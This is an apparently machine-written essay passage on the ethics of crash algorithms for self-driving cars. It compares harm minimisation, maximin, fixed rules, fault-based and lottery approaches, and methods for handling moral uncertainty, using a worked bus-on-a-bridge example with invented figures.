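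A subtler objection is that general judgments may only summarize intuitions about particular cases. People may believe that hair colour is irrelevant only because it made no difference in the many cases they have met. If intuitions about cases are unreliable, general judgments would be unreliable too. The pessimist replies that trolleys and crashes are a tiny share of the cases from which anyone learns morality, so errors about them would hardly affect general judgments. And if people had drawn their general judgments from trolley cases, those judgments would not conflict with their intuitions about the cases, as they do in the paradox.

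This reply works well for broad judgments, such as the belief that killing is worse than injuring, which people have learned from experience in all parts of life. It is weaker for judgments about traffic, because someone who believes that a car should spare bystanders on the sidewalk may well have formed that belief by imagining a crash.

### Which general judgments survive?

Experiments can test whether general judgments really are more reliable. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people what counts for or against an act, not whether they would allow it. In one experiment, 199 participants read a trolley case about either "Abigail" or "you". They then said whether an innocent bystander's death counted against the act and whether five people's survival counted in its favour. Their answers did not detectably differ between the two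 versions. This is weak evidence of stability, because Horvath reports that a large later experiment found no effect of changing the person even on ordinary verdicts about whether to allow an act. Andow also tested other framings and found little or no effect in most of them, though order had some influence in at least one experiment.

More surprisingly, about a quarter of the 199 did not agree that the bystander's death counted against the act. In another experiment, about a fifth of participants said that saving five lives counted in favour of acting in one trolley case but not in the other. Perhaps they thought the question was whether the act was right overall. A later replication made clear that it was not, and agreement rose to around 90 percent, about as high as the share who correctly answered a simple logic question comparing people's heights.

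Hardly anyone disputes that killing fewer people is better than killing more, that killing is worse than injuring, and that a human life matters more than an animal's. These judgments are the most likely to hold up when people have time to think. The last also matches what Sütfeld and colleagues found in virtual reality, where people ranked humans above animals. An engineer can put all three into a planner with some confidence. The car should hit a dog rather than a child, and cause a broken leg rather than a death.

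Some other judgments are plausible but more open to dispute:

- It is more acceptable to endanger someone who has broken the traffic rules, for example by running a red light, than someone who has kept them.
- People who travel by car should not shift the risks of doing so onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen a way of travelling that is less dangerous to others.
- It is worse to kill someone who is not taking part in traffic at all, such as a customer at a sidewalk café, than someone who is.

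Each of these judgments holds only when other things are equal, which they seldom are in a crash dilemma. The judgment about numbers supports the choice made by Faulhaber and colleagues' volunteers who drove onto the sidewalk to save a larger group, but the judgment about people outside traffic counts against it. Both judgments can be true, but the car still needs a rule for how many lives saved in the street would justify killing one person on the sidewalk. Philosophers also disagree about whether some factors, such as a victim's age, should count at all.

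The same thing happens on Goodall's bridge. If the bus is full, the number of people at risk is a reason to send the car over the edge. But the bus caused the danger by leaving its lane, which seems a reason not to make the people in the car bear the harm. The bus driver is at fault, though, not the passengers. People can use general judgments to identify what matters here, and they can agree on much of it even when their verdicts on the case differ. To choose a path, the planner also needs a relative weight for each consideration.

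## Does any moral theory give a usable rule for crashes?

A moral theory might supply the weights that general judgments leave out, since it should give a verdict in every case, including new ones. But when Nyholm (2018) surveyed the field in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, very few papers had adopted one theory and worked out what it implied for crashes. Franziska Poszler, who helped design the ethical planner described earlier, says in a press release on Presseportal that relying on traditional theories "ultimately led to a dead end", because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle.

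Some theories do give a definite answer, however, and Goodall's bridge is a good place to compare them.

### The bridge in numbers

Goodall proposes a simple formula for scoring a path. Like the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, it multiplies harm by probability, and it adds up the results for every outcome the path could have:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of x if the car takes that path. Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part and the severities the most morally difficult.

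Suppose the car has one occupant, the bus carries n people, and only deaths count. The figures here are invented to show how the rules work. If the car tries to squeeze past, there is an 80 percent chance that the bus stays where it is. The corner impact would then kill the car's occupant with probability 0.5 and each person on the bus with probability 0.04. Multiplying by 0.8 gives risks of 0.4 and 0.032. The table shows these alongside the risks for the other two paths.

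| Path | Occupant's risk of death | Risk to each person on the bus | Expected deaths | With 10 on the bus | With 50 on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veer off the bridge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 + 0.02n | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Squeeze past | 0.4 | 0.032 | 0.4 + 0.032n | 0.72 | 2.0 |

Squeezing past is more dangerous for everyone than hitting the bus head-on, so the real choice is between the head-on crash and the drop.

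### Harm minimisation

Harm minimisation means choosing the action with the lowest expected total harm. On these numbers, the car should hit the bus if fewer than 30 people are on it and go off the bridge if more than 30 are. At exactly 30, the two actions are equally bad.

The obvious defence of the rule is that fewer people die. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller offered another in 2017 that does not assume anyone cares about strangers. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) sets out their argument before criticising it. Suppose buyers can choose between cars that protect their own occupants above all and cars that minimise total harm. Each buyer is safer in a protective car, whatever other people buy, so everyone ends up with one. But everyone is then worse off than if all cars minimised harm, because other people's cars are a danger too. Self-interested buyers should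 therefore want a single compulsory setting. Since they don't know what position they will be in when a crash happens, they should want the setting that harms the fewest people.

In the bridge case with 50 people on the bus, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 51 people has a 1.8 percent chance of dying if the car goes over the edge and a 2.5 percent chance if it hits the bus. The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning to argue that a just society maximises average welfare.

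The argument depends on people having equal chances, but real people know something about their own risks. Someone who cycles everywhere and never gets into a car would do better under a rule that favoured cyclists. Harsanyi could answer that a fair choice has to ignore such knowledge. But that is a moral requirement, and Gogoll and Müller wanted to rely on self-interest alone.

Hübner and White object that the same reasoning supports the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". In this thought experiment, whenever two or more patients need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Fewer people die and everyone's chance of survival goes up, yet most people find the scheme monstrous. The comparison is weak in the bridge case, because the bus and the car are already about to collide, but it is stronger when a car swerves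 into a roadside café to save more people on the road.

#### The targeting problem

A car that minimises harm will also steer towards whoever is best protected. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. For the same reason, it will hit a car with a high safety rating rather than one with a low rating. Goodall thinks many people would call this unfair, because it targets people who paid for safety in order to spare those who didn't.

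Personal characteristics create the same difficulty. According to statistics Goodall cites, a 70-year-old driver in a two-car crash is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age. If a planner could recognise faces and had to choose between two drivers, it would do less expected harm by steering towards a young man than towards a woman or an older man.

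Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022), in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, add that people might stop using safety equipment to avoid becoming targets. They also discuss how human drivers could exploit the rule. For example, two drivers could deliberately block every lane of a bridge, knowing that a harm-minimising car would go over the edge to avoid them.

The worry that riders would stop wearing helmets to avoid being targeted is probably exaggerated, since helmets help in every ordinary crash and these dilemmas are rare. It would still be unfair to hit a rider because they wore one. A designer can leave such facts out of the planner's inputs, as Geisslinger and colleagues did with age and gender. But a planner with no data on helmets will sometimes hit the rider who is more likely to die, so its designer is accepting some extra deaths for the sake of fairness and is no longer simply minimising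 harm.

Adding up different kinds of harm also causes problems. If engineers measured harm in money, using insurers' estimates, the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars. If damage to cars adds up, a thousand of them could outweigh the injury. Kauppinen proposes counting a harm only if it is serious enough to be weighed against the other harms at stake. The parked cars would then not count, but someone would still have to judge which harms are comparable.

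### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the action under which the worst-off person fares best. On the bridge, the car's occupant is the worst-off person whichever path the car takes, and the occupant's risk is lowest in a head-on crash with the bus. The car therefore hits the bus, however many people are on it. With 80 on board, the crash causes 1.9 expected deaths, compared with 0.9 for going off the bridge.

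The rule comes from Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair rules are those people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs. The American philosopher Derek Leben turned this idea into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and then does the following:

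1. It finds the lowest survival probability that each action gives anyone.
2. It chooses the action for which this lowest figure is highest.
3. If two actions tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If nothing separates the actions in the end, it picks one at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5 percent chance of survival. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 1 percent chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 99 percent chance. The algorithm chooses the option whose lowest survival chance is higher, so the car brakes. The expected toll is 3.81 deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving. If the 5 and 1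 percent figures were swapped, the car would swerve. A real planner is unlikely to estimate survival precisely enough to justify risking four lives on that difference.

#### The case for maximin

Maximin looks more reasonable if people's complaints are compared one at a time. If the car goes off the bridge, its occupant can complain of a 90 percent risk of death. If it hits the bus, the occupant still has the strongest complaint, but the risk is now 30 percent. Each person on the bus can complain only of a 2 percent risk, a much weaker complaint than the occupant's about the drop. Contractualists such as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon compare individual objections in this way without adding them together, so they do not treat 50 small complaints as equal to one large one.

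Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, also offers a way of choosing among moral theories, which the argument from human difficulty assumes nobody has. Leben holds that morality developed to solve the practical problem of getting self-interested creatures to cooperate, and that a theory is better if it solves that problem better. He argues that contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to, does this best and leads to maximin. But Gogoll and Müller also started from self-interested people who need a common rule, and they arrived at harm minimisation, so people who accept Leben's test could still disagree about which rule passes it.

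#### Objections to Leben's algorithm

The philosopher Geoff Keeling replied to Leben in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), arguing that it is doubtful self-interested people would choose maximin behind the veil. He uses a standard axiom of decision theory, which says that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there should be some chance of C so small that they would accept it to get A instead of B the rest of the time. For example, people who cross a road to buy a better lunch accept a tiny risk of death for a small benefit. Somebody who cared only about the worst possible outcome would never cross, and self-interested people do not normally choose like this.

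Rawls could reply that people behind the veil do not know the probabilities, so they have reason to be unusually cautious. This reply is less convincing for Leben's version, which relies on probabilities. Keeling notes that everyone wants to survive, but that a probability of survival is a gamble and may not be the kind of good Rawls had in mind.

Keeling also points out that Leben's rule gives different advice if the car knows exactly what will happen. Suppose one action would certainly kill four people and the other would certainly kill one. The worst-off person dies either way, so the rule compares the second worst-off, who lives only if the car spares the four. The rule therefore saves the greater number. It seems strange that a little uncertainty should make the car sacrifice four people to raise the lowest chance of survival from 1 percent to 5 percent. The result under certainty also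 depends on how the program handles ties. If it sets aside every tied figure at once, as Philosophical Disquisitions describes, it removes all the deaths from the comparison and chooses at random between killing one person and killing four.

Leben replies to the complaint about numbers that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between maximin and harm minimisation, since it applies to both. Maximin doesn't solve the targeting problem either. Hitting a rider with a helmet leaves the worst-off person with a better chance of surviving than hitting a rider without one, so under maximin the car should hit the rider with the helmet.

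A designer could combine the two rules. According to IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues aims both to minimise overall risk and to prioritise those who would be worst affected. On a full bus, those aims conflict, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Fixed rules

Engineers could give the car rules to obey instead of a quantity to maximise or minimise. The best-known rules for machines are the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

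Asimov devised the laws to show how such a system goes wrong, and Goodall describes how they would go wrong on the road. Sudden braking can give passengers whiplash, so a car that followed the First Law literally could not brake hard even to avoid a collision. It might never drive at all, because any trip carries some risk of injuring somebody. Leben adds that the law needs a definition of harm and a threshold for how likely a harm must be to count. On the bridge, the law forbids all three paths and also forbids doing nothing.

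Ranking the rules helps with some conflicts. Charisi and colleagues describe a system that puts principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a fixed order and picks the least unethical action by that order. Kauppinen sketches a finer ranking of five classes of harm, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The car first makes sure it kills nobody, then minimises serious permanent disabilities, and so on.

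A ranking is most useful when the available actions break different rules, but on the bridge every path risks a death. A strict ranking also needs a cut-off, because otherwise a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody would outweigh the near certainty of somebody losing a leg. In Kauppinen's sketch, the car moves on to the risk of disability once the risk of death is negligible, and someone has to decide what counts as negligible.

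A much simpler rule would be never to swerve, which would send the car into the bus however many people were on board. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, treats this as a new trolley problem, asking how it could be right to ban swerving if it is also right to divert the trolley. Hübner and White suggest that one reason may be that other drivers can anticipate a car with fixed constraints more easily than one that works out the best path each time. This reason doesn't apply to the trolley, which has no other traffic around it.

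### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot's two kinds of duty reflect the common view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates the difference with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. Bob may not clear the road by pushing a boulder onto a man trapped on the slope below. But if the boulder is already rolling towards the man, Bob may drive on without stopping to block it. In both cases the man dies, and Bob could prevent his death only by losing his own life.

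It is hard to say which side of this line a programmed car falls on. A human driver who freezes and runs somebody over has done harm, even without moving, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver. Nobody has that relationship to a self-driving car. Some philosophers think autonomous machines are more like earthquakes than people, so only the results of their behaviour would matter. Others would count them as agents of a kind. Woollard thinks there may be no correct answer yet, and that society may need to settle the matter by convention.

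Engineers can't ignore the distinction, though. In one of Woollard's cases, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die from the delay, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. One person dies either way, so counting deaths doesn't settle what the car should do. Woollard says the car must stop, and that the best explanation is that running the pedestrian over would be doing harm.

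The permission to allow harm applies less well to self-driving cars. Woollard discusses Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, which a self-driving car could save only by ramming the motorcyclist. Even if ramming were permissible, requiring a human driver to do it would be too demanding. But an empty car has no body or life of its own to protect, and programming it to intervene takes no more effort in principle than programming it not to. Woollard concludes that the law could reasonably require empty cars to intervene, provided that intervening is permissible.

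The situation changes again when the car has passengers. Suppose it could save the crowd by placing itself in the motorcycle's path. The passengers don't do anything, but the car puts them at risk by using itself as a barrier. This raises something like the objection to harming people as a means, which is part of the doctrine of double effect.

The doctrine of double effect does not settle the bridge case. None of the three paths uses anybody as a means, since nobody's death or injury would help to save anyone else. The doctrine accepts harm as a side effect only if the good achieved is important enough to justify it. To judge this, the engineer has to compare the risk to the occupant with the risks to the people on the bus, and the doctrine was supposed to help with that comparison.

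### Involvement and fault

Hübner and White would have the car minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but give special protection to those who are not. Under their rule, it should not drive into a café to save people on the road, even if that would reduce the number of deaths.

They offer two definitions of "involved" without choosing between them. Under the first, people are involved if the crash would affect them were the car to take no action. Under the second, they are involved if they have voluntarily entered traffic and can be expected to know its dangers. The definitions often agree, but a motorist in the next lane is involved only under the second, and customers in a café that the car is already skidding straight towards are involved only under the first. An engineer would therefore have to choose one definition. On the bridge, everyone is involved under both, so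 the proposal gives the same answer as harm minimisation.

Kauppinen thinks the important question is who created the danger. In one example, three students racing home jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking. Kauppinen says the driver should not endanger the man to save the students, because they took a foolish risk and he didn't. In a second example, misleading signs send three marathon runners off the closed course and in front of a car. Kauppinen says the driver should steer towards a lone pedestrian instead, because the runners could not have known about the danger and so keep their full claim to protection.

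On this view, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they acted voluntarily, were in a position to know that their action created a real risk of it, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. They do not deserve to be hurt, but if somebody must bear the risk, it should be them. Kauppinen defends this partly on contractualist grounds, arguing that people who could easily have avoided creating a danger have a weaker complaint about bearing it than people who had no part in it.

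The same reasoning applies to users of self-driving cars. Suppose a well-maintained car goes out of control and will hit a woman sunbathing in a park unless it crashes into a ravine. The user has done nothing blameworthy, but chose to travel in a heavy machine that can go wrong. Kauppinen concludes that, by default, the car should put the greater share of the risk on its user. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that such users are responsible, because they acted no differently from other users and were unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may excuse users from blame, but doesn't give them a right to pass the danger on to someone else.

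Even if Kauppinen is right about responsibility, a car would struggle to apply the principle. Its sensors may detect three people in the road, but not whether they are careless students or lost runners, which depends on what they knew. Breaking a traffic rule is easier to detect, but Arfini and colleagues point out that a mild infraction, possibly unrelated to the crash, is not enough to put someone at fault.

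On the bridge, the bus driver might have fallen asleep after ignoring obvious signs of tiredness, or might have had a heart attack without warning. The car cannot detect which happened. Even if it could, the passengers are innocent in both cases, and no path would endanger only the driver.

Kauppinen suggests that human drivers might take control in places where cars are likely to meet other people and where this kind of judgment is likely to be needed. But in a sudden emergency, those drivers would have a second or less to act, and would be unlikely to assess anyone's responsibility in that time.

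### Lotteries

Some philosophers think fairness requires leaving the choice between victims to chance. If a car tosses a coin to decide whether to kill one person or five, all six have an equal chance of living. But on average three people die, whereas always sparing the five would kill only one.

A lottery can also take responsibility into account. In the case of the sunbather, Kauppinen suggests that the car might endanger its user with a probability of, say, 4/5 and the sunbather with a probability of 1/5, because the user is slightly more responsible. A computer could do this easily. But it is unclear why the figure should be 4/5 rather than 3/5 or 9/10, and people around the car would find it harder to predict what it would do.

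### Where the theories agree

The theories agree on more than these disputes suggest. Apart from literal rules like Asimov's, any of them can accept that killing is worse than injuring, other things being equal. They can also accept that injuring a person is worse than damaging property, and that nobody's life counts for more because of their wealth, race or occupation.

The theories also give a common reason to reject an action that is worse for everybody. In the bridge case, this rules out squeezing past the bus. Engineers could build all of this into a car without deciding which theory is correct.

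The theories disagree about whether many small risks can outweigh one large risk, whether it matters that a person is well protected or at fault, and whether a car may draw bystanders into a crash. These questions arise only when the car cannot keep everyone safe, which is a small part of driving. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that a car in normal conditions can meet everybody's claim to safety at once, for instance by slowing down near cyclists. Claims conflict in abnormal conditions, such as when a collision is inevitable. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that cars also distribute risks among people in regular traffic, so the boundary between normal and abnormal conditions is not perfectly sharp.

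Even in a crash dilemma, the theories may give the same answer for different reasons. If the bus carries fewer than 30 people, harm minimisation and maximin both require the car to crash head-on, and so would a rule of protecting the car's occupant.

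## If the right answer is unknown or does not exist, how can a strategy be chosen?

Suppose the bus on Goodall's bridge carries 40 people. With the invented figures used earlier, going off the bridge causes 0.9 expected deaths and hitting the bus head-on causes 1.1, so a car that minimises harm goes off the bridge. A car that follows maximin hits the bus, because that lowers its occupant's risk of death from 90 to 30 percent. An engineer who finds both rules plausible still has to program one response.

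What the engineer should do depends on why the question is hard. Philosophers and computer scientists have given four explanations, and each suggests a different remedy:

- There is a right answer, but nobody knows what it is. Engineers could then weigh the theories by how likely each is to be true.
- There is a right answer, but the car can't compute it in time. Engineers could then look for a cheaper approximation.
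- Good moral judgment exists, but nobody can write it down as rules. The car would then have to learn it from examples, or leave the choice to a person.
- No option is the right one. Somebody then has to choose without a right answer to find, and the question is who.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied the idea to self-driving cars in "Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty", a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop the general theory in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In their account, the decision-maker gives each moral theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is to be true. Under each theory, every option also gets a score for "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for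 choosing it. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's score for an option by the theory's credence, then adds the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness. When the scores allow this calculation, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the option with the highest total.

A simpler policy, called My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this does not account for how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 51 percent confident in a theory under which act A is permissible and act B is slightly wrong, and 49 percent confident in a theory under which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. Under My Favorite Theory, they should choose A, which seems reckless.

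The policy also depends on how people count theories. An engineer with 60 percent credence in harm minimisation and 40 percent in maximin would send the car off the bridge. The engineer might then realise that harm minimisation has two versions, one counting only deaths and the other also counting severe injuries, and give each 30 percent. Maximin would now be the favourite, so the car would hit the bus, even if both versions of harm minimisation still recommend driving off the bridge.

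Some people doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories, since a true one would be true necessarily and not by chance. MacAskill and colleagues answer that mathematical truths are necessary too, yet it makes sense to assign probabilities to them when we don't know the answer. For example, people who haven't worked out the 1000th decimal digit of π should treat the chance that it is a 7 as one in ten, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins them a dollar if it is.

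### Theories without a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness appears to settle the bridge case. Let p be the engineer's credence in harm minimisation, and 1 − p the credence in maximin. Harm minimisation scores a path by its expected deaths, and maximin by the highest risk of death any one person faces. Lower scores are better.

| Path | Harm minimisation | Maximin | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
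| Veer off the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.8p |

The car should hit the bus if 0.3 + 0.8p is less than 0.9, which is true when p is below 0.75. If p is 0.6, the total for the head-on crash is 0.78, so the car should hit the bus.

But if the engineer divides all of maximin's scores by four, maximin still ranks the paths in the same order in every case. The weighted totals change, however, and the car should now hit the bus only if p is below about 0.43. If p is 0.6, the drop scores 0.63 and the head-on crash scores 0.69, so the car goes off the bridge. The decision can therefore change with the scale even though the engineer's moral beliefs have not, and neither theory provides a way to determine which scale is correct.

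Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome called it "devastating" for theories of moral uncertainty and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal". Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) encounter the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, where they train software agents on simple trolley cases. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", adding the numbers gives the second theory far too much influence.

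One argument for scoring both theories in probability of death is that they then agree on how bad each path is when only one person is in danger, because expected deaths and the highest individual risk are the same number. But this scale favours harm minimisation when many people are in danger, since expected deaths rise with every passenger on a bus, while nobody's individual risk can exceed 1. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar bias between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which divides that sum by the number of people. If the two are scaled to count equally in a world with one person, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism in nearly every decision about a world with billions.

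### Letting the theories vote

If theories have no common scale, engineers can treat the problem as an election in which each theory has votes in proportion to their credence in it. Under the Borda rule, a theory gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. This requires only a ranking, so it works even for theories that don't measure how much worse one act is than another. Variance voting uses each theory's scores. It rescales them to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), weights them by credence and adds them up. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule for theories that only rank options, and variance voting for theories that give scores but share no scale.

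The table shows the results of applying these methods to the bridge with 40 people on the bus. The car hits the bus if credence in harm minimisation is below the figure shown. The last column leaves out the option of squeezing past, which both theories rank below a head-on crash.

| Method | All three paths | Without squeezing past |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Borda rule | 0.67 | 0.50 |
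| Variance voting within this one decision | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, both in probability of death | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same, with maximin's scores divided by four | 0.43 | 0.43 |

At a credence of 0.6, the Borda rule and variance voting both send the car into the bus if squeezing past is among the options, and off the bridge if it isn't. It seems absurd that listing a path nobody should take could change the choice. Ecoffet and Lehman trace this kind of problem to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If a voting system has no random element, ignores irrelevant options, and never picks an option that every voter likes less than another, it must let a single voter decide everything. A designer can reduce the effect by equalising the spread of scores over all the situations a car is likely to meet, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, but then has to decide which situations to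 include.

Another system they tested gives each theory a fixed number of votes to use over a series of decisions. This can rule out compromises, because all of a theory's votes may go to the option it ranks highest, even if it ranks another almost as high.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a "moral parliament", in which delegates for each moral theory debate and then vote. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, simulated one without the debate. They used 51,122 people's answers to 13 online crash dilemmas to calculate how closely each person followed six principles, three utilitarian and three deontological. They then filled 100 seats in proportion and counted how many principles each voting method respected or violated. The Borda rule seemed to do best on average. But they think declaring a winner would be misleading, because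 results varied widely between dilemmas and depended on how they had turned each principle into a formula.

An unlikely theory with enormous scores can also determine the choice. Suppose the engineer has 1 percent credence in a theory under which hitting the bus is a hundred times worse than a death is under the other theories. That adds one point to the total for hitting the bus, enough to send the car off the bridge in both versions of the calculation above. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) discusses this problem. Equalising the spread of scores limits it, but also means ignoring theories under which the stakes really are higher.

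Engineers could also avoid using a single score. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The designer imagines each way a decision could turn out, then asks whether the decision was defensible given what was known at the time. This suits a strategy that has to be justifiable to the people it puts at risk. In the bridge case, the designer would have to defend the decision to both the family of the car's occupant and the families of people on the bus. But both sides could have a reasonable complaint, and the designer would still have to judge whose was stronger.

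These methods weaken one premise of the argument from human difficulty, which says that moral theory can't supply a strategy because the theories conflict. An engineer can act sensibly without knowing which theory is true. In the table, every method recommends hitting the bus if credence in harm minimisation is below 0.43, and going off the bridge if it is above 0.8. Between those values, the methods disagree, so the engineer has to choose among methods instead of theories.

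The engineer also needs a source for the credences. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) estimates them from people's choices, sorting the public into a few groups with distinct moral preferences. This method measures how many people hold a view, not how likely the view is to be true.

### The cost of computing an answer

A car that judges paths by their consequences has very little time to predict those consequences. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, draw on work by the philosopher Jakob Stenseke to give three reasons why this is computationally demanding. The number of possible courses of action grows very rapidly, prediction takes a lot of computation when information is incomplete, and it takes even more when other people are involved.

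If a car can choose among five manoeuvres every half second, it has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences over five seconds. If the bus driver can also do any of five things at each step, the number of combinations rises to about 95 trillion. Trajectory planners therefore compare only a limited set of paths.

Szabo and Modgil describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin while the country is under blockade. With little time to compute, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and that saving the insulin will therefore save more lives. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. A simple rule, such as going first to any room where someone is in immediate danger, doesn't require this forecast. Szabo and Modgil propose that a machine should lower its credence in a theory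 for any action whose consequences it can't predict reliably.

They prove that this can lead the machine to choose an action that every theory ranks below another. On the bridge, suppose the engineer's credence in harm minimisation is 0.6, but the car can't predict how many people on the bus a corner impact would kill. The engineer therefore cuts the credence to 0.1 for squeezing past and leaves it at 0.6 for the other two paths. Squeezing past now scores 0.1 × 1.68 + 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.53, which is lower than 0.78 for the head-on crash and 0.9 for the drop. The car therefore squeezes past, even though this is more dangerous than a head-on crash for everyone involved.

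Szabo and Modgil don't think such results are necessarily a fault. They compare the results to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. On the bridge, though, the choice would be hard to defend to anyone in either vehicle. A designer can avoid it by discarding every path that is worse for everybody than some other path before weighing the rest.

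The amount of computation required is a good reason to give cars simple rules for some situations and to do most of the thinking before they go on the road, but it doesn't explain why people disagree about the bridge. A faster computer could improve the estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 deaths, but it couldn't determine whether small risks to 40 people outweigh a large risk to one. Maximin also needs predictions of risk, so the computation they require is no reason to prefer it to harm minimisation.

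### Can moral knowledge be written down?

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. However carefully people write down their moral outlook, he argued, applying the rules mechanically will sometimes give a result they think is wrong. Jonathan Dancy adds that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason at all in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to give it back, but not if they stole it from a library. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) used the idea that morality can't be reduced to rules to argue against autonomous weapons. They reasoned that if nobody can codify morality, no list of instructions can replace a person's moral judgment.

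Rules for vehicles fail in this way. Szabo and Modgil mention the legal philosophers' example of a park that bans vehicles to keep walkers safe. The rule would also keep out an ambulance for an injured person, which its makers surely didn't intend. Kuilman and colleagues imagine a car that follows a rule against harming bystanders so literally that it avoids hitting one by driving into the ground floor of a crowded building.

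A car can learn from examples instead of written rules, but someone has to supply good examples. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this is difficult because crashes are rare, which leaves little to learn from, and because moral choices may have no obviously correct answers to train on. A car can also learn the wrong lesson. Kuilman and colleagues point out that if every pedestrian who is halfway across a crosswalk in the training data is crossing legally, the car may treat being halfway across as what makes a crossing legal.

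McDowell and Dancy may well be right that rules will always leave something out, but that doesn't mean all rules are equally bad or that cars should do without them. Traffic law is a written code with gaps and exceptions, and roads are much safer with it. The argument also compares the machine with a wise person who takes in the whole situation. That comparison is fair when a soldier has time to consider whether to fire, but a driver with a second to react can't use whatever wisdom they have.

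It is also unclear who has this wisdom about crashes. If people with trained judgment could see the right answer in a particular case without rules, experts' verdicts should be fairly stable, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' verdicts on Switch depended on which case they had read first. McDowell could reply that a philosophy degree doesn't make anyone virtuous, but an engineer would still need a way to find the people whose judgment the car should copy.

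### When no option is right

The explanations so far assume that there is a right answer. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, questioned this in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). Discovering that one of two conflicting beliefs about the facts is false removes any reason to hold it, but a person who acts on one of two conflicting obligations may still feel bound by the other, and may regret breaking it even if they would make the same choice again. Williams took this as a sign that the other obligation still held. On this view, a car on the bridge might wrong somebody whatever it does.

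However, regret is weak evidence. In later work, Williams himself described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels terrible in a way that a spectator would not. The driver did nothing wrong, so feeling this way doesn't prove that someone broke an obligation.

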